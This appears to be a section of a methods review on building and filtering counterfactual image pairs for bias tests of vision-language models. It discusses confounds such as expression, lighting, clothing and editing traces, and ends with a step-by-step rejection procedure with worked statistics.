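Hausladen and colleagues measured how strongly CLIP responds to such differences, using 18,000 synthetic faces. They chose two images that differed in one attribute, such as gender or smiling, and calculated how much that difference changed CLIP's match between the face and words like "friendly" or "powerless". They did this 1,000 times per attribute for each of eight dimensions of social judgment.

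Smiling changed the judgments more than age did. Overall, expression, pose and lighting caused about as much variation as age, race and gender. The largest variation came from switching to a different face of the same race and gender. If the two people in a counterfactual pair look unrelated, their other facial differences could therefore affect the judgments more than the intended change does.

These comparisons depend on how large the changes were. The expressions ranged from a frown to a broad smile, and the lighting included light from below, which looks unnatural. Most leftover differences in a checked pair are probably smaller. The significance tests also treated thousands of comparisons from only 100 starting faces as independent, so the ranking of attributes is less certain than the p-values suggest.

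Lighting and pose also affected CLIP's scores differently from expression. When the lighting changed, a face's match with positive words and its match with negative words tended to rise or fall together (average correlation 0.93), as they did when the pose changed (0.79). As a face began to smile, its match with words like "powerful" rose while its match with words like "powerless" fell (−0.99). If a bias probe asks a model to choose between a favorable and an unfavorable description, a changed expression therefore probably distorts the result more than changed lighting does.

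The effect of a smile also varied by group. It was strongest for Black women, whose least-smiling faces had the lowest competence scores of any group and whose most-smiling faces had the highest. Adding the same smile to both faces in a pair would therefore change a Black woman's score more than a white man's. A test that used only frowning faces could reach the opposite conclusion about Black women from one that used only broad smiles.

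Hausladen and colleagues noticed that brightness varied slightly with smiling in their images. When they adjusted the brightness and repeated the analysis, the results changed only slightly. Repeating the analysis after such an adjustment is a good way to find out whether a known leftover difference matters.

### Clothing and hair

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tested six open generative models instead of CLIP. They made about 50 edited versions of each of 500 synthetic faces, changing one feature at a time, and reviewed 90% of the images by hand. For each of 25 kinds of judgment, the models chose between a favorable and an unfavorable word, such as "wealthy" or "poor". Each model answered every question 12 times, with different wording orders and random seeds.

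Kolli and colleagues report the difference between demographic groups as a standard deviation, which averaged 0.030 for gender and 0.038 for ethnicity. The standard deviation of two values is half the gap between them, so the share of favorable answers differed between men and women by about 6 percentage points on average.

Some changes in appearance had effects about as large as the gender gap, or larger. The median shift was 16.7 points for worn or distressed clothing, 12.1 for formal clothing and 5.4 for messy hair. The clothing images showed the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders, so the framing may explain part of those shifts. The messy hair images had the same framing as the originals, but their shift is not measured in quite the same way as the gender gap. The gender figure averages the size of the gap across judgments, whereas favorable and unfavorable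 shifts can cancel out in the hair figure.

About 15 of the 34 changes analyzed accounted for nearly 80% of the total effect. Clothing, facial hair, makeup and glasses had large effects, while hair color had almost none. The effect also depended on the question asked. On average, the changes raised the share of "stylish" answers by 24 points and "wealthy" answers by 11, but hardly affected judgments of honesty or loyalty. A slightly different collar could therefore distort a test about salaries while hardly affecting one about honesty.

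A feature can affect measured bias even when it is the same in both images. Long hair lowered the share of favorable answers by 2.1 points for men and raised it by 0.6 points for women. If both people in a pair had long hair, the gap would therefore be 2.7 points more favorable to women than in the same pair with the original hair. Both pairs are nonetheless valid under a narrow definition of gender.

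Larger models are also sensitive to presentation. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) found that editing details such as background and lighting could shift the choices of nine leading vision-language models in tasks that included choosing between job candidates. The edits were designed to be persuasive, so accidental differences probably have smaller effects.

### Altering real photographs

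Hirota and colleagues measured the effect on the bias score itself, using their four collections of real photographs. They asked generative models 81 questions about the people shown, covering personality, skills and suitable occupations. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unsure". Their measure of bias is the yes-rate gap:

yes-rate gap = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women

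They then altered the photographs in one of four ways: shifting the colors, changing the brightness, blacking out 10 to 30% of the objects, or blurring the background. In a check of 200 strongly altered images, people could still recognize the person's gender almost every time. For each alteration, Hirota and colleagues calculated

relative change = 100 × |original gap − new gap| / |original gap|

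Even the weakest blurring of the background changed the gap by up to 175% in the generative models. In versions of CLIP, the same blurring changed the bias score by up to 43%. This score measures how overrepresented men or women are among the top 1,000 images for prompts such as "a photo of a doctor".

The largest percentages come from very small gaps. The next table shows four results for slight blurring, with all gaps in percentage points.

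| Model and photographs | Original gap | Gap after blurring | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 166% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 0.65 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 104% |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | 3.82 | 4.92 | 1.10 | 29% |

For Qwen2-VL, a change of 0.67 points on one collection counts as a 104% change, while 1.10 points on another counts as 29%. Hirota and colleagues excluded original gaps below 0.5 points because they make the percentage unstable, but a gap of 0.92 points makes it almost as unstable. Among the results they kept, no alteration moved the gap by more than about 2.1 points.

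Small shifts can still matter when researchers compare models. On the FACET photographs, Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap of the five models tested. After Hirota and colleagues blacked out 20% of the objects, its gap rose from 0.65 to 1.20 points, the second largest.

The published gaps are also averages over many questions, so opposite biases can cancel out. If a model favored men by 20 points on one question and women by 20 points on another, the average would be zero. The shifts on individual questions may therefore be much larger than 2 points.

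Blurring nearly tripled the first two gaps in the table. If the backgrounds had caused those gaps, blurring should have reduced them. The backgrounds may instead have hidden part of a bias, or the blur may have changed how the models responded to the people. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Changes in brightness had little effect, usually below 10% for the generative models and below 2% for CLIP. The main exception for CLIP was the PHASE collection, where one version's score changed by up to 13%. Lighting was also most closely associated with gender in PHASE, which fits the idea that a feature distorts a comparison when it differs between groups.

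This is consistent with the finding that lighting affects CLIP's judgments of faces, because lighting can raise or lower both men's and women's scores and leave the gap between them almost unchanged. Hausladen and colleagues measured how far a judgment moved when one face was lit differently, while Hirota and colleagues measured whether the gap moved when they changed the brightness of everyone's photographs. Those brightness changes were also modest, at no more than 30 levels out of 255.

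These percentages show that the surroundings can influence the score, at least in generative models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the only size tested. They do not estimate the error in a set of checked counterfactual pairs, because the photographs were not such pairs and showed men and women who were different people in different places.

### Removing altered expressions from FOCUS

The FOCUS dataset allows a more direct test because every version of a photograph has the same background. Chen and colleagues removed the images in which the person's expression differed from the usual one for that photograph. They then repeated the analysis of which of two people a model chooses when asked whom it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions.

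The order of preference among demographic groups hardly changed after filtering, with a rank correlation of 0.940 between the results before and after (1 means an identical order). But rank correlation does not measure changes in the size of the preferences. The groups' win rates, meaning how often a model chose someone from each group, moved by an average of 6.9 percentage points. For comparison, when two groups competed directly, the win rates were on average 18 to 29 points away from an even split, depending on the model.

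The pattern is therefore robust, but its exact size is not. The two analyses also share most of their comparisons, which makes a high correlation more likely. Chen and colleagues report this check only for the question about approaching someone, so changed expressions could have affected judgments of income or education differently.

They also tested whether the results depended on faces that did not match the body, such as a man's face on a body that looked female. For salary, the gender gap was 0.129 across all images, 0.112 where the new face had the same gender as the person in the original photograph, and 0.148 where it did not. The corresponding gaps for education were 0.104, 0.091 and 0.121. Both gaps persisted when face and body matched, so mismatches do not explain them.

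However, the matched images are no longer counterfactual pairs. All the men are in photographs that originally showed men, and all the women are in photographs that originally showed women, so clothing and setting may differ too. Using both groups of images gives a better estimate. If the effects of the face and the rest of the photograph simply add up, then for salary

face + rest = 0.112

face − rest = 0.148

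The effect of the face is therefore 0.130, about seven times as large as the effect of everything else in the photograph, which is −0.018 and in the opposite direction. This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than the matched images alone, although this reasoning would be wrong if the models responded to the mismatch itself.

In another check, Chen and colleagues flipped images from left to right. Flipping changed about 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers, but they found no significant change in the differences between groups. An irrelevant visual change can alter many individual answers without creating a visible bias, as in the example where smiles are equally common on both sides. Judging from the confidence intervals, the sample was about 80 images, so this check could have missed a moderate change in the group differences.

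The stable pattern in FOCUS is compatible with the large percentages that Hirota and colleagues found. FOCUS shows each group against the same backgrounds, so a model's general preference for certain backgrounds mostly cancels out, unlike in ordinary photographs. The percentages also depend on the size of the original gap. An increase of 2 points triples a 1-point gap but raises a 40-point gap by only 5%.

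The choice of editor could be a bigger problem for FOCUS than changed expressions. Chen and colleagues remade 120 of the images with an OpenAI editor and compared the gender gap for each occupation. The gap had the same direction with both editors in half to all of the occupations, depending on the tested model and the question. Chance alone would produce agreement in about half. Some of the reversals may be noise, since there were only 20 images per occupation from each editor, but a gender gap for one occupation, measured with one editor, is still weak evidence of bias.

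### Editing traces as a gender cue

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* that models can learn to guess gender from traces of image editing. They trained models on photographs of men and women. In some of the photographs, they had masked the person and used an image model to fill the area with a synthetic person, a technique called inpainting.

One training set combined the real photographs with inpainted versions showing a person of the other gender. Because the real photographs contained more men, most of the inpainted people were women. Another contained only inpainted people, with both genders in every scene.

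The researchers then inpainted a random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph. They used the original caption as the prompt, so the person's gender should have stayed the same. The table shows how many men each of two image classifiers predicted for every woman. The true ratio was 2.3 men per woman in both versions of the test.

| Training images | Classifier | Original test photographs | Inpainted test photographs |
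|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | ResNet-50 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Real only | Swin-T | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Real and inpainted | ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Real and inpainted | Swin-T | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Inpainted only | ResNet-50 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Inpainted only | Swin-T | 2.1 | 2.0 |

After training on the mixed set, Swin-T predicted "man" for about 76% of the original photographs but only 38% of the inpainted ones. It had apparently learned to associate signs of inpainting with women. When every person in the training set was inpainted, these signs were equally common for men and women, and the predictions barely changed. Predictions from the classifiers trained only on real photographs also shifted slightly, so inpainting may have made some people's gender harder to recognize.

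The cue may have included visible changes as well as faint traces. The researchers made 30 inpainted versions for each gender and used software to choose the best one. But people who compared a sample of these images with the originals judged the objects the pictured person was holding or standing near to be similar only 57% of the time.

These classifiers learned the cue from images made in the same way as the test images. A vision-language model has usually not trained on the pairs in a bias probe, so the cue could affect its results much less. But if a probe compares original photographs of men with edited images of women, any response to the editing will look like a response to gender.

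Rejecting pairs during validation can make traces of editing more common in images of one gender, even when the original images show equal numbers of men and women. Jung and colleagues started with equal numbers, but their annotators rejected more of the CelebA pairs in which a man had been edited into a woman. Most of the remaining edited images therefore showed men, so traces of editing were more common in the images of men than in those of women.

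## When to reject a pair, a set or an attribute

Removing faulty images makes a bias probe more accurate, but it also changes which people and situations the probe covers. Researchers may remove a single pair or a whole counterfactual set. If the pair generator can't depict a target attribute without changing something else, they may have to drop that attribute from the probe.

### Faulty pairs

Researchers should reject a pair if the target attribute did not visibly change, or if a non-target attribute changed in a way that could affect the answer to their question. If the target attribute failed to change in 10% of pairs and those pairs were kept, a real gap of 20 percentage points would be measured as about 18.

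A non-target difference may matter for only some questions. If the man in a pair wears an expensive watch and the woman doesn't, the researcher can keep the pair, record the watch, and exclude the pair only from questions about wealth.

Researchers can tolerate more faulty pairs in training than in a bias test, where faulty pairs affect the measurement directly. Jung and colleagues trained classifiers on small pictures of animals and vehicles, using visual noise in place of a demographic attribute. Even when they made between 20 and 60% of the training pairs faulty, their method did considerably better than ordinary training on both of their fairness measures.

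### Faulty images in a set

A set of 12 images contains 66 pairs, and each image appears in 11 of them. If one image is bad, the researcher can remove it and keep the other 55 pairs.

This doesn't work as well if the bias score uses the whole set. Thoughtworks describes a measure for Cultural Counterfactuals that compares the salary a model suggests in one setting with the average for all settings in the set. Suppose a set shows the same woman in six religious settings, and a fault in one image raises the suggested salary by $12,000. The set's average rises by $2,000, so the woman appears $2,000 worse off in each of the five settings whose images have no fault.

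The main test in SocialCounterfactuals also needs complete sets. Howard and colleagues gave models a neutral prompt, such as "a construction worker", and counted how often each combination of race and gender appeared among the top results. Discarding whole sets, rather than only the bad images, avoids leaving some groups with fewer pictures to retrieve, an imbalance that could look like bias.

### Attributes that a generator can't isolate

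Howard and colleagues planned to include religion in SocialCounterfactuals and tried six labels: Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and agnostic. Stable Diffusion drew nearly identical people for some labels, including Christian, atheist and agnostic. When the images did differ, they differed mainly by race. The researchers dropped religion because the images either failed to show it or confounded it with race. They also dropped 63 personality traits, such as "helpful", because the generator depicted them poorly, which made race and gender less clear in the images.

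Filtering would not have solved the problem with religion, because a program or annotator looking for recognizable Hindus and Muslims might have kept the images with the strongest racial cues. Cultural Counterfactuals later made religion testable by changing the place instead of the person, so when an attribute fails, researchers may only need another way to show it.

Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, rejected some attributes before generating images. They adapted written questions about stereotypes into pictures of two people and asked models, for example, which one was the secretary. They left out sexual orientation and nationality because these often have no distinct visual cues. For the same reason, they excluded comparisons between transgender and cisgender people and between people with and without mental health conditions. A generator asked to depict these differences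 would probably have relied on stereotypes.

Rezaei and colleagues kept religion as an attribute. Each picture shows two different people, matched by software on age, gender and race, so race should not distinguish the religions. Annotators then checked for other unintended differences. However, the software used only five racial categories. Of two people labeled "Asian", one could look Indian and the other Chinese, and the model might respond to that difference instead of religion.

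### How much researchers discard

The share of images that researchers keep depends heavily on whether they discard failures or try again.

| Dataset or part of a dataset | Candidates | Kept | Share kept | Treatment of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals, race and gender | 104,000 sets | 7,936 | 7.6% | Discarded |
| SocialCounterfactuals, physical characteristics and gender | 104,000 sets | 5,052 | 4.9% | Discarded |
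| SocialCounterfactuals, physical characteristics and race | 104,000 sets | 836 | 0.8% | Discarded |
| SocialCounterfactuals, total | 312,000 sets | 13,824 | 4.4% | Discarded |
| CelebA-CF | 720 pairs | 230 | 32% | Discarded |
| Cultural Counterfactuals | – | 59,827 images | Over 98% | Regenerated |

A dataset can be good even if only a small share of its candidates pass. Howard and colleagues deliberately made 100 candidates for every set of captions so that they could be selective. Larger sets are also less likely to pass, because every image has to be good enough. If each image independently had an 84% chance of passing, about 12% of sets of 12 would pass, but only about 0.5% of sets of 30. After the first filter, 12.6% of sets of 12 and 0.9% of sets of 30 remained. A researcher who wants to test many combinations at once should therefore expect to lose most of the candidates.

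The losses also eliminated 102 of the 260 occupations that Howard and colleagues started with. Results from the remaining 158 may not apply to the missing ones, especially if those were lost because the generator could depict only one gender in them.

Regeneration keeps more of the planned dataset but can still change its content. Cultural Counterfactuals replaced the photograph of a place if repeated regeneration failed, which favored places that were easy to recognize and combine with a person. The finished dataset may therefore contain more grand mosques and fewer plain prayer rooms than the original photographs did. A model could respond more strongly to an unmistakable setting than to an ordinary one.

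Changing the prompt after a failure carries a similar risk. Rezaei and colleagues generated 50 pictures of each character, and if fewer than 25 passed the automated filter, a person added details to the prompt and tried again. If characters described as poor needed extra details more often than wealthy ones, those details could become a confound. Researchers can guard against this by adding the same details to both characters' prompts.

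### How filtering changes the sample

For CelebA-CF, the annotators rejected 57% of the 360 edits that started with a woman and 80% of the 360 that started with a man. That left about 155 pairs that started with a woman and about 72 that started with a man (these don't add up to the 230 pairs kept because the published percentages are rounded).

The filter may also have created a link between gender and hair color. Jung and colleagues say they balanced the starting photographs for both sex and blond hair, yet they report that most blond people in CelebA-CF are women and most of the men are not blond. They attribute this to the imbalance in the original celebrity collection, but a balanced selection should have removed that imbalance. More likely, annotators rejected edits of blond men especially often.

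A simple correction is to calculate the gap separately for each direction of editing and average the two. Suppose the gap is 10 points in pairs that started with women and 4 points in pairs that started with men. The average over all the remaining CelebA-CF pairs would be about 8 points, but weighting the two directions equally would give 7. If the editor succeeded mainly with men who already had soft features, however, giving those men more weight would not make them representative of the other men.

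Selection can also change the measured bias. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tests image generators with stereotyped, neutral and anti-stereotyped versions of the same prompt. Two judges scored the images before and after the researchers selected prompts for the benchmark. After selection, the gap between the stereotyped and neutral images was 38 to 48% as large as before, but the gap between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped images had hardly changed, so the neutral images for the selected prompts were closer to the stereotype. Such selection is acceptable if the benchmark is meant to collect difficult cases, but its average no longer describes how the generators respond to the original set of prompts.

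Researchers should set their rejection rules before they see the tested model's answers. If they recheck only the pairs with surprising answers, they will find faults mainly in those pairs, and rejecting the faulty pairs will push the result toward what they expected.

### Bad pairs that remain after checking

Suppose 30% of candidate pairs are bad. The annotators catch 80% of the bad pairs and wrongly reject 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, they will keep 60 bad ones and 665 good ones, so 60/725, or about 8%, of the kept pairs are still bad. In general, the share that remains bad is

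*b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

where *b* is the share of candidates that are bad, *c* is the share of bad pairs that annotators catch, and *f* is the share of good pairs they wrongly reject. With the same annotators, about 2% of the kept pairs would be bad if 10% of the candidates were bad, and 24% if 60% were. Careful checking can't fully make up for a poor pair generator.

A group with more rejected pairs may also have more faults among the pairs that remain. If annotators caught 95% of bad pairs and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones in both directions of editing, the rejection rates of 57% and 80% in CelebA-CF would imply that 58% of the edits of women and 83% of the edits of men were bad. About 7% of the kept pairs that started with women would still be bad, compared with 21% of those that started with men. The annotators' real accuracy is unknown, but reporting the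 second panel's results separately for each direction would show whether the kept pairs differed in a similar way.

Automated filters make similar mistakes. Roy and colleagues had a trained evaluator score 900 images, half of which their software had accepted and half rejected. The evaluator disagreed with the software on 14.1% of them, despite a weighted kappa of 0.778. If the disagreements were split evenly between accepted and rejected images, the evaluator would have rejected about 14% of the images the software accepted.

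### Majority, unanimous and graded rules

Using more annotators reduces the number of bad pairs, but how much depends on the voting rule. The table assumes three annotators judge independently, with the same accuracy as in the first example.

| Rule | Bad pairs caught | Good pairs lost | Share of kept pairs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 80% | 5% | 8.3% |
| Reject if at least two of three object | 90% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
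| Reject if anyone objects | 99% | 14% | 0.4% |
| Reject only if all three object | 51% | 0.01% | 17% |

"Unanimous" could describe either of the last two rules, so researchers have to state whether annotators must agree to keep a pair or to reject it. Rejecting a pair when anyone objects works well if new pairs are easy to generate and the expected bias is small. A majority rule keeps more pairs and prevents one unusually strict annotator from having a large effect on the dataset. As in the earlier five-vote example, both rules will catch fewer bad pairs if annotators miss the same differences.

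A graded rule bases rejection on the size of each difference. Annotators might rate smiling from −2, if the man smiles much more, to +2, if the woman does. The researcher can then set a strict limit for a question about friendliness and a looser one for a question where smiling matters less. Unlike a simple vote to reject, the ratings also show who smiles more.

Even a strict limit may not remove a confound completely. Suppose the true differences in smiling follow a bell curve with an average of +0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher removes every pair with a difference larger than 1 in either direction, about 66% of the pairs remain, and the women in them still smile slightly more, by about 0.09 on average. The researcher should check the average after filtering as well as each pair.

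### A hard case: GeoBiaset

Some datasets suit one question but not others. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's apparent race affects where a model thinks a photograph was taken. They inserted people of seven races and two genders into 329 photographs of places, with and without a request for clothing associated with the person's race. This produced 28 edited versions of each photograph, or 9,212 in total.

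The editing prompt asks for a person who resembles a reference photograph, looks "pretty", faces the camera and seems to belong in the scene. It also asks the editor to keep the background and lighting. But Niccoli and colleagues state that composition and background may vary between versions. Their measurements outside the inserted person correspond to a typical difference from the original photograph of about 25 brightness levels out of 255.

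A vision-language model, rather than people, checked each image for severe faults, such as extra limbs. If it found one, the editor tried again, up to 100 times. Because the model checked one image at a time, it could not detect whether a building had moved or disappeared.

If the editor carries out a request for a "pretty" person equally for every group, the request limits the results to attractive people but does not confound them. It becomes a confound if, for example, the editor adds makeup to women but not to men, or lightens some people's skin. Whether this matters depends on the research question.

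| Question for the tested model | Importance of the "pretty" instruction | Importance of changes in composition and background | Reasonable use of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the photograph taken? | Probably low | High, because the person may hide a landmark or the editor may alter one | Usable if the researcher checks the backgrounds separately for each race |
| How much does this person earn? | High, because looks and grooming may affect the answer | High, because the setting suggests wealth | Reject unless people check the clothing, grooming and setting |
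| Does this person seem friendly or attractive? | Very high | Moderate | Reject as a test of race or gender alone |

Niccoli and colleagues addressed the first question with a control. GeoCLIP, a model built to locate photographs, placed 81.9% of the original photographs within 2,500 kilometers of the correct location, but only 55.3% of the edited ones. The researchers then put a black shape over the inserted person and over the same area of the original photograph. Accuracy was 73.4% for the covered originals and 72.7% for the covered edits, so hiding part of the scene accounted for 8.5 points of the drop and changes to the background for only 0.7.

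The background effect was larger with other coverings, at 1.9 points with gray and 5.8 points with blur. Blur leaves some of the inserted person's colors visible, so the blur figure probably includes part of the person's effect. Even 5.8 points is much smaller than the total drop of 26.6 points.

This is good evidence that background changes do not explain most of the average drop. It is weaker evidence about differences between races, because the averages combine all the inserted people. For example, if the editor made Black people larger in the frame than white people, the Black people would hide more of the scene. Sorting the covered images by race would test this.

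Niccoli and colleagues attribute about 65.5% of the drop directly to demographic features of the inserted person. This overstates what the control shows, because inserting a person of any race could change the model's prediction. Comparing the inserted groups is more informative. When GeoCLIP had originally chosen the correct region, inserting a Black person made it choose another region 38.4% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a white person. If the scenes remained equally visible, this difference suggests that the person's overall appearance, including clothing, affected the prediction.

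Leaving clothing out of the edit request does not isolate an effect of facial features, because the editor could still dress people according to racial associations. When the request included race-associated clothing, GeoCLIP's accuracy fell by another 15.5 points for Black people but rose by 0.4 points for Middle Eastern people. Pairs with different clothing are therefore suitable only for testing the person's whole appearance.

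### A procedure for deciding

The following procedure combines findings from the studies and calculations above, but it is not an established standard. It applies to pairs used to test a model for bias, because a researcher testing the pair generator itself needs to keep the faulty pairs.

1. Write down the question for the tested model, the definition of the target attribute and the non-target attributes that could affect the answer. Do this before looking at the model's answers.
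2. Reject a pair if the target attribute did not visibly change or a relevant non-target attribute clearly did. Record minor differences and their direction.
3. Remove a bad image from a set if the remaining comparisons don't depend on it. Otherwise, reject the set.
4. Compare rejection rates and remaining differences by group and direction of editing. If the target attribute nearly always brings the same confound with it, reject the attribute or find another way to depict it.
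5. Estimate how far the remaining differences could move the result, and compare this with the measured gap.
6. Repeat the analysis on the strictest subset of pairs.

The fifth step depends on the direction of the confound as well as its size.

| Effect of the remaining difference | Measured gap much larger than the possible error | Measured gap similar to or smaller than the possible error |
|---|---|---|
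| Increases the measured gap | Report the gap and a lower, corrected estimate | Do not treat the gap as evidence of bias |
| Reduces the measured gap | Report the gap as a probable underestimate | Do not conclude that the model is unbiased |
| No consistent direction | Keep the pairs and report the uncertainty | Collect more pairs or use stricter ones |

Suppose a model favors women by 12 points on a question about competence. Only the woman smiles in 8% of the kept pairs, and in a separate test a smile adds 30 points. The smiles therefore contribute 2.4 points (8% of 30), so most of the gap remains. If the measured gap were 3 points, the smiles could account for most of it. If the model favored men by 12 points instead, the measured gap would understate the bias because of the smiles, and rejecting the whole dataset would discard good evidence.

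The final, strictest subset could include only pairs that every annotator accepted and in which nobody reported a relevant difference. The researcher should keep the same balance of occupations and editing directions as in the main analysis, or weight each one equally. Otherwise, a change in the result could come from a different mix of pairs.

A smaller subset also gives a less precise estimate. Suppose the gap is 12 points across 400 pairs, with a margin of error of 4 points. The strictest 100 pairs might show a gap of 7 points with a margin of about 8. That is compatible with both no gap and the original 12 points, so it doesn't show whether the faulty pairs caused the bias. To investigate further, the researcher can draw many random subsets of 100 pairs with the same balance of occupations and editing directions. If a gap as small as 7 points is common among them, the decrease may be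 due to chance. If it is rare, the rejected pairs probably affected the result, and the researcher should make more pairs that meet the strict standard before drawing a conclusion about the tested model.
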